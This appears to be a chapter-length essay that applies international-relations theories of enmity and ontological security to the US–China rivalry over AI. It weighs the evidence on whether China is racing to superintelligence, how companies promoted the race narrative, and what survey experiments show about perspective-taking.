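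In *Anarchy is what states make of it* (1992), Alexander Wendt argued that states learn who their enemies are. Many realists held that anarchy, the lack of any authority above states, forces them to compete for power. Wendt answered that anarchy and military strength can't by themselves determine whom a state fears. American power means something different to Canada than to Cuba, and Soviet missiles worried Washington in a way that British ones did not.

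Wendt illustrated this learning with an imagined first meeting between humans and aliens. If a thousand spaceships arrive and destroy New York, humans will treat the visitors as enemies. If one ship arrives with what seems to be a message of peace, they will be wary but will probably try to reassure it. Each response shapes the next, and after enough exchanges both sides have settled expectations about each other and themselves. In his 1999 book, *Social Theory of International Politics*, Wendt described three relationships that can result. Enemies don't accept each other's right to exist, rivals accept it but still compete, and friends settle disputes without violence and help each other against attack. By these definitions, the United States and China are rivals.

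Wendt thought enmity would be hard to unlearn, because states that behave generously fare badly in a competitive world, and a government that changes course may have to break commitments to its voters and allies. He deliberately left domestic politics out of his argument, but conceded that it might matter more than anything states learn from each other.

David Campbell's *Writing Security* (1992) puts more weight on what happens at home. It argues that nothing is a danger until somebody interprets it as one. A Chinese model that matches an American one on a coding test could be described as a commercial problem, a scientific achievement or a threat to the free world. A government that chooses the last description is also telling its citizens that they belong to the free world, so its foreign policy helps to produce the identity it says it is protecting. NSC-68, the 1950 policy paper that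 made the case for a large American military build-up, gives this some support. It described building a healthy international community as a policy the country "would probably pursue even if there were no Soviet threat", but it presented containment as a response to the Soviet Union.

In *Ontological Security in World Politics* (2006), the political scientist Jennifer Mitzen argued that states can grow attached to the routines of a long rivalry because these routines keep their sense of self stable, even when the conflict makes them physically less safe.

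| | Where the enemy comes from | Could a state do without one? |
|---|---|---|
| Schmitt | Any political community needs one | No, though it could change enemies |
| Wendt | States learn it from how others treat them | Yes, if both sides behave differently for long enough |
| Campbell | Governments and commentators name dangers abroad | In principle, if people found another way to say who they are |
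| Mitzen | A long rivalry becomes a habit that a state relies on | Yes, if new routines replace the old ones |

### How does a state become attached to a rivalry?

Mitzen begins with individuals. People can cope with ordinary risk by estimating how likely each outcome is, but someone who doesn't know which dangers matter can't plan and may stop feeling able to act. People therefore need **ontological security**, a stable sense of who they are, as well as physical safety. They get much of it from routines, especially those with people who matter to them. Because routines are automatic, they keep most worries out of mind.

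People also grow attached to routines they never wanted. Mitzen gives the example of an aspiring actor who waits tables. He thinks of himself as an actor, but everyone he meets treats him as a waiter. After ten years he may not care much about getting a big part, because he has become comfortable with the identity his daily life supports.

Something similar could happen to two states in a prisoner's dilemma. Both want only to be safe, but neither knows whether the other does, so both race. After many rounds, neither has learned anything about what the other really wants, but each has learned to predict what the other will do. Although the rivalry is dangerous, this predictability lets each state plan budgets, train officers and interpret the news.

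Each state still thinks of itself as peaceful while the other treats it as a likely aggressor. Mitzen expects each state's identity to change, because a state can't stay peaceful in any meaningful sense if nobody recognises it as peaceful. It becomes what she calls a competitor, which doesn't particularly want the other side's territory but is always ready to compete, whatever the prize. Each state began racing to be safe, but racing is now part of its identity, and it depends on the other state to have someone to race against.

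Not every state has to depend on an enemy for its identity. Mitzen distinguishes rigid attachment, where a state clings to a routine for its own sake, from flexible attachment, where it can ask whether the routine still serves a purpose. States with flexible attachments can learn from new evidence.

The psychological evidence behind this argument is weaker than it looked in 2006. Mitzen cites experiments in which people reminded of their own deaths became more attached to their groups and more nationalistic. Many Labs 4, a later multi-laboratory project, failed to reproduce a well-known effect of this kind, in which American students reminded of death preferred the author of a pro-American essay. Some supporters of the theory behind these experiments dispute how the project analysed its data. Mitzen also relies on the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who had graduate students break social conventions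 at family dinners and on the subway. People first tried to explain the odd behaviour away and then became upset. This shows that people dislike broken routines, but it is weak evidence about rivalries between nuclear states.

### Why might reassurance cause anxiety?

Suppose Beijing invited American inspectors into its largest data centres for a year and asked for nothing in return. If fear drives the rivalry, American officials should be suspicious at first but relax as the inspectors confirm that China is hiding nothing.

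Mitzen's theory implies that officials used to the rivalry might not relax at all. They might read the offer as a trick, whatever the inspectors found, because evidence doesn't change habits. Or they might believe it and find that unsettling, because they would have to ask what the chip controls were for, which research still needed to be secret, and what it meant to lead the world in AI if the country they had been trying to beat wasn't racing. They knew how to answer such questions under the old routine. Mitzen writes that after a generation of rivalry neither side knows how to be a state that wants only security.

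The earlier stag hunt can show how much difference this makes, although Mitzen doesn't use numbers. Mutual restraint was worth 4, racing alone 3, a mutual race 2 and restraint alone 0. Now suppose that giving up the rivalry lowers a state's payoff by c, whatever the other side does. If p is the chance that the other side restrains, the expected payoff is 4p − c for restraint and 2 + p for racing, so restraint is the better choice only if p is above (2 + c)/3.

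| Cost of giving up the rivalry (c) | What would persuade the state to hold back |
|---|---|
| 0 | More than a 67% chance that the other side will too |
| 0.5 | More than an 83% chance |
| Between 1 and 2 | Inspection good enough to rule out racing alone |
| Above 2 | Nothing, because it prefers a mutual race |

With 1.5 subtracted, mutual restraint is worth 2.5. This is less than the 3 from racing alone, so the state would race even if it completely trusted its rival to hold back. But it is more than the 2 from a mutual race, so the state would sign an agreement if inspectors made it impossible for either side to race alone. The state would refuse a perfectly verified limit only in the bottom row. Mitzen's strongest statements fit that row, since she says that states in an entrenched rivalry prefer conflict to cooperation "on a deep level". A weaker attachment to the rivalry could still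 make trust harder to build without ruling out an agreement.

She argues that nobody calculates c, an important point that the sum leaves out. The attachment works through habit, so officials may sincerely say they want the rivalry to end and still reject each chance to end it.

Splitting a large bargain into small steps may not help either. The Oslo peace process between Israel and the Palestinians was meant to build confidence that way, but it failed. Mitzen thinks both sides were too attached to the conflict to learn from the steps. But by her own account, Israel used loopholes in the agreement to build settlements, and the Palestinians did too little to curb terrorism. Two frightened sides with no attachment to the conflict could have lost faith for those reasons alone.

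Her remedy is to build new routines before the old ones end. She suggests regular public meetings where governments state their aims and have to justify their actions, as the European powers did in the Concert of Europe after Napoleon. If she is right, the AI dialogue could be useful even when it produces nothing, provided that the meetings continue and are partly public. An understanding about military AI that the world knows about mainly from a television interview would be less useful.

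### China in the American story, and America in China's

Chengxin Pan (2004), in *The 'China Threat' in American self-imagination*, argued that American academic writing about a "China threat" came mainly from how Americans saw themselves, together with a kind of realism based on a desire for absolute certainty and security. Pan's argument is closer to Campbell's claim than to Mitzen's because it depends more on how Americans interpret China than on any habit the two countries share.

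According to a reader's notes, Pan's article (2021) starts from American exceptionalism, the belief among many Americans that their country is fundamentally different from others and has a mission to improve the world. For those who believe history is heading towards American-style democracy, a country that gets rich without it is evidence that they may be wrong. Pan thought this was why Americans saw a threat in China but not in India or Australia. He also thought that international terrorism and, to some degree, China had replaced the Soviet Union as America's enemy.

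Some of the evidence comes from how Americans interpreted particular events. In 1999 the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, which Washington called an accident. When China protested, the commentator Robert Kagan took the protests as proof that China saw America as an enemy, and dismissed the public anger as orchestrated by Beijing. If anger about a bombed embassy counts as evidence of hostility, almost any Chinese reaction would. In 2001 an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island, and the Chinese pilot died. American commentators attributed Beijing's demand for an apology to Confucian culture, and treated the spy flight itself as normal.

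The comparison with India and Australia is weaker. Australia is an American ally, and neither it nor India claims Taiwan. China's economy had also quadrupled between 1978 and 2004, and any theory in which states fear rising powers would predict some alarm at that growth. Pan's reading of the texts shows that exceptionalism shaped how Americans described China, but not how worried they would have been without it. In a later book, Pan argued that the Western image of China as an opportunity also reflects the West more than it reflects China. That fits the idea that Americans expected a richer China to become more like them, and were disappointed.

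America has played a similar role in China's national story. In *From Paper Tiger to Real Leviathan*, Wang Jisi describes how Chinese people in the decades after 1949 learned that the United States was China's main security threat and the most sinister of the Western powers, trying to corrode Chinese culture and national identity with decadent bourgeois ideas. They also heard that it was a "paper tiger", badly wounded by Vietnam, Cuba and its own racial conflict. Fear of invasion explains why America was seen as a security threat, but the warning about culture suggests that resisting America had become part of being properly Chinese.

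In *Never Forget National Humiliation* (2012), the political scientist Zheng Wang argued that after suppressing the 1989 protests, the Communist Party rebuilt its legitimacy around the "century of humiliation", the period from the Opium War to 1949 when foreign powers repeatedly defeated and exploited China. Schools and museums taught this history in a campaign of patriotic education. Japan and Britain are more prominent villains in it than the United States, but any foreign attempt to hold China back can fit the story.

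The same events in AI would therefore affect the two national stories differently. A successful Chinese model is hard to reconcile with the American story that freedom produces the best technology, while American chip controls confirm the Chinese story that foreigners try to keep China weak. To reassure China, an American would have to do more than explain that the controls are defensive.

But China has changed enemies before. After more than twenty years of hostility, including a war in Korea, Mao received Richard Nixon in Beijing in 1972. Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on their border in 1969, and Mao had come to see Moscow as the greater danger. Fear of the Soviet Union explains the change well. Schmitt could explain it too, since Mao only exchanged one main enemy for another. It is harder for Mitzen to explain, because both governments dropped a routine that had lasted a generation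 once they had a strong enough reason.

### Do states really need enemies?

Abizadeh (2005) argues in *Does Collective Identity Presuppose an Other?* that the usual arguments that a group's identity requires an outside group rest on a fallacy, because they assume that what is true of each person must be true of the group. A person may need other people to develop a sense of self, since it comes partly from conversation and from being recognised. It doesn't follow that a group needs another group, because its members can already talk to and recognise each other. In principle, all of humanity could share an identity without anyone outside it.

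A group can also define itself against its own past. West Germany's leaders built much of their republic's identity on its difference from Nazi Germany, though they also had East Germany and the Soviet Union as enemies. Abizadeh's argument is a serious problem for Schmitt but much less of one for Mitzen, who can agree that no state needs an enemy and still say that a state which has had one for decades will find it hard to give up.

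Bahar Rumelili argued in a 2004 article about the European Union that even if identity depends on being different from somebody, the difference doesn't have to be hostile. The EU treated the countries of central and eastern Europe as different in ways they could change, and invited them to become members. It treated Morocco as permanently outside Europe, but not as an enemy. *Framing China*, a study of American news and political rhetoric, describes an intermediate case in which China is a "potential enemy Other", a constant threat with which the United States also cautiously works. Campbell could reply that he was describing how American foreign policy had usually worked, and never said that every difference must become a danger. Even so, Rumelili's cases show that a government could keep saying its system is better than China's without treating China as an enemy.

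Alanna Krolikowski, in a 2008 article on Chinese nationalism, was sceptical of treating states as persons with a sense of self. She argued that doing so hides the state's role as an institution that shapes how secure its citizens feel about who they are. This matters because a government that promotes a national story may be able to change it. Chinese leaders could also find the rivalry useful without being attached to it themselves.

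Mitzen expected the objection that states aren't persons. She replies that theorists who say states seek physical survival also treat them as persons, though it isn't clear what a state's body would be. East Germany, for example, ceased to exist without any of its citizens dying. She adds that people depend on their national identity for their own stability, so a state may act as if it needed a stable identity even if it has no feelings. She notes that John Foster Dulles, John F. Kennedy, Richard Nixon and Ronald Reagan had very different personalities, yet all reacted to Moscow with similar distrust. That may reflect a national habit, but all four also faced a heavily armed Soviet Union. Krolikowski's version seems easier to test, since researchers can study what leaders say in private and what happens to politicians who call for better relations.

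Dale Copeland, a realist, objected in 2000 that Wendt had neglected uncertainty. He argued that whatever two states believe about themselves, neither can be sure that the other is sincere or will stay so, so both have reason to stay armed. Wendt had already partly answered this by arguing that people and states act on what is probable, and that society would be impossible if everyone prepared for the worst possible case. The United States, for example, can't know who will govern Britain in 2060, but it isn't preparing for a British nuclear attack.

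This works less well if advanced AI might give one country a permanent advantage, because even a small chance that a friendly rival will turn hostile could then be too great a risk. Copeland's objection is therefore stronger the more powerful one expects superintelligence to be.

### What would tell attachment from fear?

The theory can also seem to fit any outcome. *Ontological Security*, an overview of the field, says that states behave morally because it sustains their self-image, and that they also behave destructively for the sake of ontological security. The theory could therefore explain peace as a state protecting its identity as a peaceful country, or fighting as attachment to the conflict. Mitzen herself says that the need for ontological security is constant and so can't explain why states behave differently. She presented her article as defining concepts and left testing for later.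 Fourteen years later, Kinnvall and Mitzen (2020), in *Anxiety, fear, and ontological security in world politics*, wrote that research had "mushroomed" but seemed to have reached an impasse.

A theorist can answer the charge by saying in advance what attachment would look like. Three observations would help to separate it from fear:

| What happens | If fear drives the rivalry | If attachment drives it |
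|---|---|---|
| The rival offers credible reassurance | Hostility falls as the offer becomes more convincing | More convincing offers cause more unease |
| The threat shrinks | Hostility fades, perhaps slowly | The old routines carry on |
| The enemy disappears | A new enemy appears only if a new danger does | The state soon finds another, even if the danger is small |

Reassurance is the best test because the two explanations predict opposite reactions to it. But the offer has to be one that a state hoping to exploit its rival would be unlikely to make, and Washington and Beijing have made few of those. Pan complained that American strategists dismissed China's friendly gestures, including help in the war on terror and signatures on non-proliferation agreements, as deception or as unimportant. An ambitious China would probably have made the same gestures, so fear alone could have led Americans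 to dismiss them.

Lasting hostility could have causes other than identity. When a threat shrinks, officials may worry that it will return, and companies that sell weapons have reason to keep the old policies going. To separate identity from these causes, researchers would want to find people who had nothing to gain from the rivalry, agreed that the danger had passed and still resisted a change. The end of the Cold War is the obvious period to study.

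Showing that a new enemy replaced an old one also takes care. Wendt wrote in 1992 that the United States and the former Soviet Union seemed unsure of their interests now that they no longer had each other to define them. But the attacks of September 2001 were a real danger, and China did become much stronger, so the United States might have worried about both even if it had never had a Soviet enemy to replace. Timing can help distinguish these explanations. American alarm about Japan was already intense in October 1989, when a Japanese company agreed to buy control of Rockefeller Center. The Soviet Union still existed, and Japan was an ally with American troops on its soil. The alarm faded in the 1990s as Japan's economy stalled, even though the Soviet Union was gone and a country that needed a new enemy should have stayed alarmed.

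Mitzen also suggests that states rigidly attached to a conflict would not argue about what the other side wants or search for ways out. American specialists constantly argue about China's aims, and some doubt that it is racing at all. The two governments have also spent much of 2026 setting up a dialogue and an incident channel. By this measure, the United States and China don't look rigidly attached to their rivalry over AI, though the people arguing about China's aims may not be the ones who decide on chip controls.

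## How do the two states describe themselves, and who says they are racing?

The American government describes the United States as the world leader in AI and says it has to stay ahead of China. The Chinese government tells foreigners that China wants to share AI, and tells its own people that China is catching up. These public texts show how far each state's description of itself relies on the other state, but they can't prove what officials believe.

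The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, begins with the claim that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote another line, that it is "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". The opening doesn't name a competitor, but the plan later calls for countering Chinese influence in international bodies and checking Chinese models for Communist Party propaganda.

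Democrats talk much the same way. In his farewell address in January 2025, Biden warned that AI without safeguards could create new threats, but said that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing it. Abiri also cites a Senate hearing that May, where the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China".

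The US government has changed how it describes China more than how it describes America. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, notes that the 2017 National Security Strategy named China a "strategic competitor" and that the Biden administration considered it the most serious long-term challenge to the international order. The November 2025 strategy treats China mainly as an economic competitor and envisages a "mutually advantageous economic relationship" with Beijing, but it still aims for American technology and standards, particularly in AI, to "drive the world forward". In September 2026, the month Trump received Xi in Washington, he declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that America was "leading China, and all others", according to Rendall and colleagues.

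China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai three days after the American plan appeared. It presents AI as a potential "international public good" and names no rival. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. A year later, Xi told the conference that he preferred a symphony of cooperation to one country's solo. Neither man named the United States, but most listeners would have understood the reference.

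China's 2017 national AI plan, written for a domestic audience, described AI as a new focus of international competition. It aimed for China to lead the world in AI by 2030 and tied that goal to the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", the party's phrase for recovering the wealth and standing that China lost in the nineteenth century. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the party's top leaders, that China had to face up to the gaps in its AI and become self-reliant in advanced chips and basic software. He also said that AI could be an international public good. Beijing's domestic and foreign messages differ in emphasis, but it doesn't hide either.

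The American message changes less with the audience than the Chinese one does. Vice-President J.D. Vance told foreign leaders in Paris in February 2025 that the United States led in AI and planned to keep its lead, and Trump said much the same in Shenzhen.

| Text | What the state says it is | Rival | Does the description need a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | A country racing for dominance | China, though not in the opening | Yes |
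| US National Security Strategy, 2025 | The source of the world's technology and standards | China, mainly in economics | Only competitors of some kind |
| Trump's statements, 2026 | The world leader | "China, and all others" | No, anyone behind will do |
| China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | A power that shares AI | None | No, though others' restrictions make the offer more attractive |
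| Xi's conference speech, 2026 | A member of an orchestra | An unnamed soloist | Partly |
| China's 2017 plan and Xi's Politburo remarks, 2025 | A nation catching up by its own efforts | More advanced countries | It needs somebody ahead, but not an enemy |

Only the first of these descriptions depends on China competing. A leader needs followers, but they can be friendly, so Trump could keep calling America the leader after signing an agreement with China, provided the agreement didn't require him to say the two were equal.

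The Chinese ideal of self-reliance is older than the rivalry over AI. Mao's government promoted it after the Soviet Union withdrew its advisers in 1960, and the slogan has stayed in use even though the adversary has changed. openDemocracy's *China’s AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* goes back further, to the reformer Liang Qichao. Exiled in Japan in 1898, Liang imagined China as a future superpower to persuade his compatriots that science was important. He wanted to escape China's own weakness, which supports Abizadeh's point that a group can define itself without an outside enemy.

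But China's refusal to talk about a race is also partly a way of contrasting itself with America, which it presents as the only one of the two that thinks in terms of rivalry. Chinese officials regularly accuse Washington of a "cold war mentality", and He and Heeks quote Beijing's complaint that "some political forces in the US" were pushing the two countries towards a new Cold War.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

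The **race narrative** is the claim that the United States and China are competing to reach decisive AI capability first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, disputes it in a 2026 book chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He argues that the story of China racing America to superintelligence, and through it to lasting dominance, is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, he contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues include a similar argument, that the actual race to AGI is mainly between companies based in the United States.

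Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is about a race to AGI or superintelligence, not about competition in general, and Chinese policy gives the claim a good deal of support. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't refer to AGI or superintelligence. The State Council issued it in August 2025 to spread AI through the economy, with a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. The five-year plan of March 2026 does mention general AI, but commits China only to "explore development paths" towards it. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which countries benefit from by using them widely rather than by getting them first.

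The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". People who use it often mean something different from what their American counterparts mean by AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao both believe that true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. If they are right, a country could have the largest data centres and still be pursuing AGI the wrong way.

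Transformer found no concerted move to bring China's computing power under central control, which a state project to reach AGI at scale would probably require. Transformer's comparison of spending is less convincing, because it sets the $2 billion or so raised by Zhipu, a small Chinese company, against the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend about $53 billion on cloud computing and AI over three years, though that is still well short of the hundreds of billions that American companies are putting into data centres.

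China might have chosen to concentrate on applications because it doesn't believe in a race to superintelligence, or because it can't get enough chips to join one. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, says that committing everything to scale wouldn't make sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less money. If the chip shortage is the main reason, China's strategy could change when its supply does. Recent evidence is mixed. Chinese companies ordered few of the H200 chips that Washington let them buy, which would be surprising if China were desperate to reach AGI first, but they have also rented a great deal of computing power abroad.

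### The evidence on the other side

Chinese military writers were using the logic of a race a decade ago. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* analyses 140 Chinese-language articles on military AI, published between 1988 and 2022. In one of them, Wang Li of a state-owned defence electronics group wrote in 2017 that "being backward means being under the control of others". Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University argued in 2016 that a country could recover from falling behind in mechanised warfare by buying new equipment, but that with AI, "once we can't catch up, we may never catch up", because a war might not leave time to do so.

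Hu's claim is close to the American idea of a decisive strategic advantage, and it comes from a Chinese writer rather than an American lobbyist. But Hu was discussing military command systems, not superintelligence. The articles as a whole are about catching up with the United States rather than overtaking it, and they express a lot of admiration for American AI. The sample also favours enthusiasts, since it includes only articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. A few authors urged caution. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that hasty adoption could bring the army "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

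Civilian scholars made related arguments after ChatGPT appeared. *A Reshaped World?*, by researchers at Huaqiao University, argued that leadership in AI would be pivotal to the global distribution of power, through technical standards, productivity and control of information. Talk of superintelligence came later. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a company conference that AGI was only a beginning and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC report from the following month, which said that some people in America had noticed the change. Wu sells computing power, so he has the same commercial reason as his American competitors to make grand promises about AI. His speech shows that at least one large Chinese company wants to build superintelligence, but it doesn't commit the government.

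Beijing has nevertheless treated AI as strategically sensitive. Amadori and colleagues point to a trillion-yuan investment announced by the state-owned Bank of China, and to a Reuters report that the authorities had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Beijing probably wouldn't discourage such travel if it regarded AI as just another technology like electricity.

Drexel's *Promethean Rivalry*, a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, makes a broader case that the race is real. Drexel argues that competition for AI dominance is "unavoidably already underway" and that many decision-makers in both countries believe they are in such a struggle. He compares it with the space race, in which Sputnik and the moon landing became symbols of the power of a whole political system, though neither brought direct military or economic benefits. He expects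 AI to have similar symbolic importance in warfare, state surveillance, genetic engineering and the handling of catastrophic risks.

Drexel also thinks racing is safer than the alternative. He thinks China's weak safety culture is probably the greatest source of catastrophic risk from AI, and doubts that Beijing would cooperate enough to reduce it. Without that cooperation, he expects a close race to lower safety standards, so he wants the United States to get as far ahead as possible. His case depends heavily on this doubt about cooperation. The 2026 agreements don't refute him, because they don't require China to make any model safer.

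Drexel and Ó hÉigeartaigh can both be largely right, because they mean different things by a race. China competes with the United States in military AI, surveillance technology, exports and prestige. There is much less evidence that its government is trying to build superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world. American politicians often use evidence of the competition as proof of that aim. But a Chinese plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, for example, could succeed through widespread use of robots in factories, without superintelligence.

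### Who promoted the race in Washington?

*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 study by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, describes technology companies and their allies as "power brokers" in the supposed race. One of the co-authors wrote the Transformer article, which draws on the study's evidence. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions in government funding to compete. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended that the United States start a Manhattan Project for AGI.

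Other companies used China to argue against regulation. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told senators in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill to require safety testing of powerful models, warned on a website paid for by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for advice on its Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply and brought it into every proposal, including one to relax copyright rules on training data.

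Defence contractors had a more direct interest. Palantir and Scale AI, then run by Alexandr Wang, both warned about China while asking the Pentagon to spend more on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. The companies stood to gain, but these sums don't prove that their warnings raised the budget, since the military had its own reasons to want AI. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the fusion of economic and security goals as a "critical asset" for American AI companies because it brings them government patronage.

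The companies disagree about what winning requires. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for tighter export controls so that China doesn't build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Each company describes the race in a way that supports roughly what it wants anyway, though Amodei's concern about authoritarian AI may well be sincere. People who believe in a race can still disagree about how to win it, but the idea of a race doesn't settle much if it can be used to argue both for selling chips to China and for withholding them.

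Transformer discloses its connections to some of the people it writes about. Its main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), also funded two research organisations that the article names as influences on Biden's China policy. Naming them is some reassurance that the article wasn't written to protect Transformer's funders.

### How AI became a matter of survival

Political scientists call this kind of argument **securitisation**, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. An official who calls Chinese AI a commercial challenge might get a research grant approved, but one who persuades his audience that it threatens the country's existence may get export bans, secret programmes or an exemption from the usual rules.

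He and Heeks use the idea to explain the popularity of the phrase "AI cold war", which they trace to a *Wired* article of October 2018. They reviewed 62 academic publications and selected policy documents. They argue that talk of an "AI arms race" already makes AI a security issue, and that "cold war" adds military imagery and encourages people to expect a repeat of the contest with the Soviet Union.

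An issue can be real and still be securitised. He and Heeks accept that AI has military uses, that governments are investing in them, and that digital technology is harder to contain than missiles. The critics they review object mainly that American writers exaggerate China's abilities. In one comparison in the review, the United States has 61 notable machine-learning models and China has 15. This criticism is weaker now, because Chinese models have since trailed American ones by about seven months on average. Some scholars make a criticism more closely tied to identity, arguing that the arms-race story draws on older racial stereotypes to present China as an alien civilisation, as American commentary on Japan did in the 1980s.

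The two countries differ in who presents AI as a security matter. In the United States, He and Heeks find that it is mainly technology companies, defence officials and intelligence agencies, all trying to persuade the government or the public. In China, it is the central government. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that Beijing does this to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Local officials with other spending priorities will presumably find it harder to ignore AI once the central government has tied it to national security. Zeng adds that old anxieties about technological backwardness and the party's need to protect its rule make the message easier to accept.

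ChatGPT aroused both anxieties. According to Zeng's later work, China responded by developing its own systems and regulating them at the same time. Since August 2023, its rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". American companies invoke the Chinese threat to argue for fewer rules, whereas treating AI as a security threat has also led to more rules in China.

Each country's alarm about AI has grown partly in response to the other's plans. Chinese strategists paid close attention when the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy in 2014, which they saw as a plan to use AI and other technologies to preserve America's military lead. They were shocked again in 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a leading Go player. That year the White House also published two reports on AI, which many Chinese strategists took as a sign that America was making AI a national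 strategy. China published its own AI plan in 2017, and *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* cites analysts who found it strikingly similar to the American documents. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to the plan's publication.

### Cause, by-product or tool?

A self-description can affect policy directly, if officials act on it even when doing so has serious drawbacks. It can be a by-product of rivalry, in which case it should become harsher or milder as relations change. Or companies and officials can use it to get money or light regulation, in which case it should change whenever their interests do.

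In the United States, the evidence is strongest for the claim that companies use the race narrative as a tool, but the tool only works if policymakers are receptive. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, says it is an "open secret" in the capital that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done. Lobbyists didn't create that receptiveness on their own, and their success doesn't show whether it comes from fear or identity.

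Belief in the race also seems to have shaped policy under Biden. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with his senior officials turned to China, and that the officials had calculated every move to keep China from winning. These conversations are better evidence than a speech, though the officials still chose what to reveal. The export controls of October 2022 cost Nvidia sales in China, a huge market, so they are hard to explain as a favour to industry.

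Those officials could have acted from fear alone, though Paul Triolo suggests in The Cairo Review that ideology also mattered, because an early concern about anyone misusing advanced AI turned into a concern about China as an "authoritarian" state. But Washington has since approved sales of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which aren't democracies either. China's system of government probably makes Americans more alarmed by its power, but wouldn't be enough to alarm them without that power.

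Under Trump, officials have kept calling the competition a race, but the goal has shifted from building superintelligence to winning customers. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI czar, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology instead of China's. Still talking of a race looks a little like the attachment Mitzen describes, in which a routine continues after its original purpose has gone. It also suits the many technology investors close to the administration, and no available evidence distinguishes between the two explanations. The milder language about China in the 2025 strategy and the sale of H200 chips fit the idea of a by-product better, since both came as the two governments were trying to preserve a trade truce.

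The evidence suggests that in China, talk of falling behind is primarily a tool the state uses to direct money and effort into AI. China's emphasis on self-reliance in chips also comes partly from American restrictions, since a country that can buy the best chips abroad has less need to make its own. The older story of humiliation and recovery probably helps drive China's ambition to catch up, but it offers little reason to race for superintelligence in particular. Outsiders have no equivalent of the Axios conversations to reveal what Chinese leaders say in private.

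American descriptions can also affect the argument inside China. Samm Sacks, who was at the Shanghai conference in July 2025 when the Action Plan came out, reports that one Chinese participant said its first line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single secondhand remark, but it describes a real difficulty caused by a sentence that was probably written for American readers.

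## Does describing a rival differently change support for cooperation?

If one sentence about a race can make it harder for people in China to argue for guardrails, a different sentence might make it easier. Researchers test ideas like this with survey experiments, in which they randomly assign people to read different descriptions of a rival or a problem, then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, any clear difference in the answers probably comes from the text. Descriptions can change some answers in these experiments, though often not in the direction peacemakers hope.

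### Seeing the other side's point of view

In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) ran parallel experiments on the Chinese and American publics. They looked for the thinking behind a security dilemma, in which people see their own country's actions as defensive and don't notice how threatening the other side finds them. They found it in both countries, more strongly in China.

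They also tested the obvious remedy of asking people to take the other side's perspective. This changed which policies people preferred, but often towards escalation. An American who imagines being a Chinese official might realise that chip controls look threatening and want to relax them, or he might conclude that any Chinese official would want Taiwan and the lead in AI, and that America should prepare. Abbe (2026), reviewing behavioural research for American security officials, also warns that perspective-taking can amplify the conflict with China.

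The experiment gives the identity explanation some support, because Kertzer and his co-authors concluded that perspective-taking can backfire when people perceive threats to their "identities and goals". But a threat to goals may be just an ordinary conflict of interest, which would alarm even people with no attachment to the rivalry. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), which reuses data from experiments in both countries to study the South China Sea dispute, found the opposite effect: perspective-taking reduced support for escalation. It has not been peer reviewed, so it is weaker evidence, but the conflicting results are a reason not to assume that perspective-taking generally backfires.

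Other attempts to reduce people's sense of threat have done little. In *How Intractable is the Security Dilemma?*, Bell and Quek (2025) surveyed both publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to think about four things that should make a rival less frightening: offensive and defensive weapons can look different, the two economies depend on each other, both countries have nuclear weapons, and the other side is frightened too. None of the four easily reduced people's sense of threat. This suggests that explanation alone may not reassure people, but reading about a reassuring fact is a weak substitute for living with it. Ten years of inspections, for example, might reassure someone who was unmoved by a paragraph about them.

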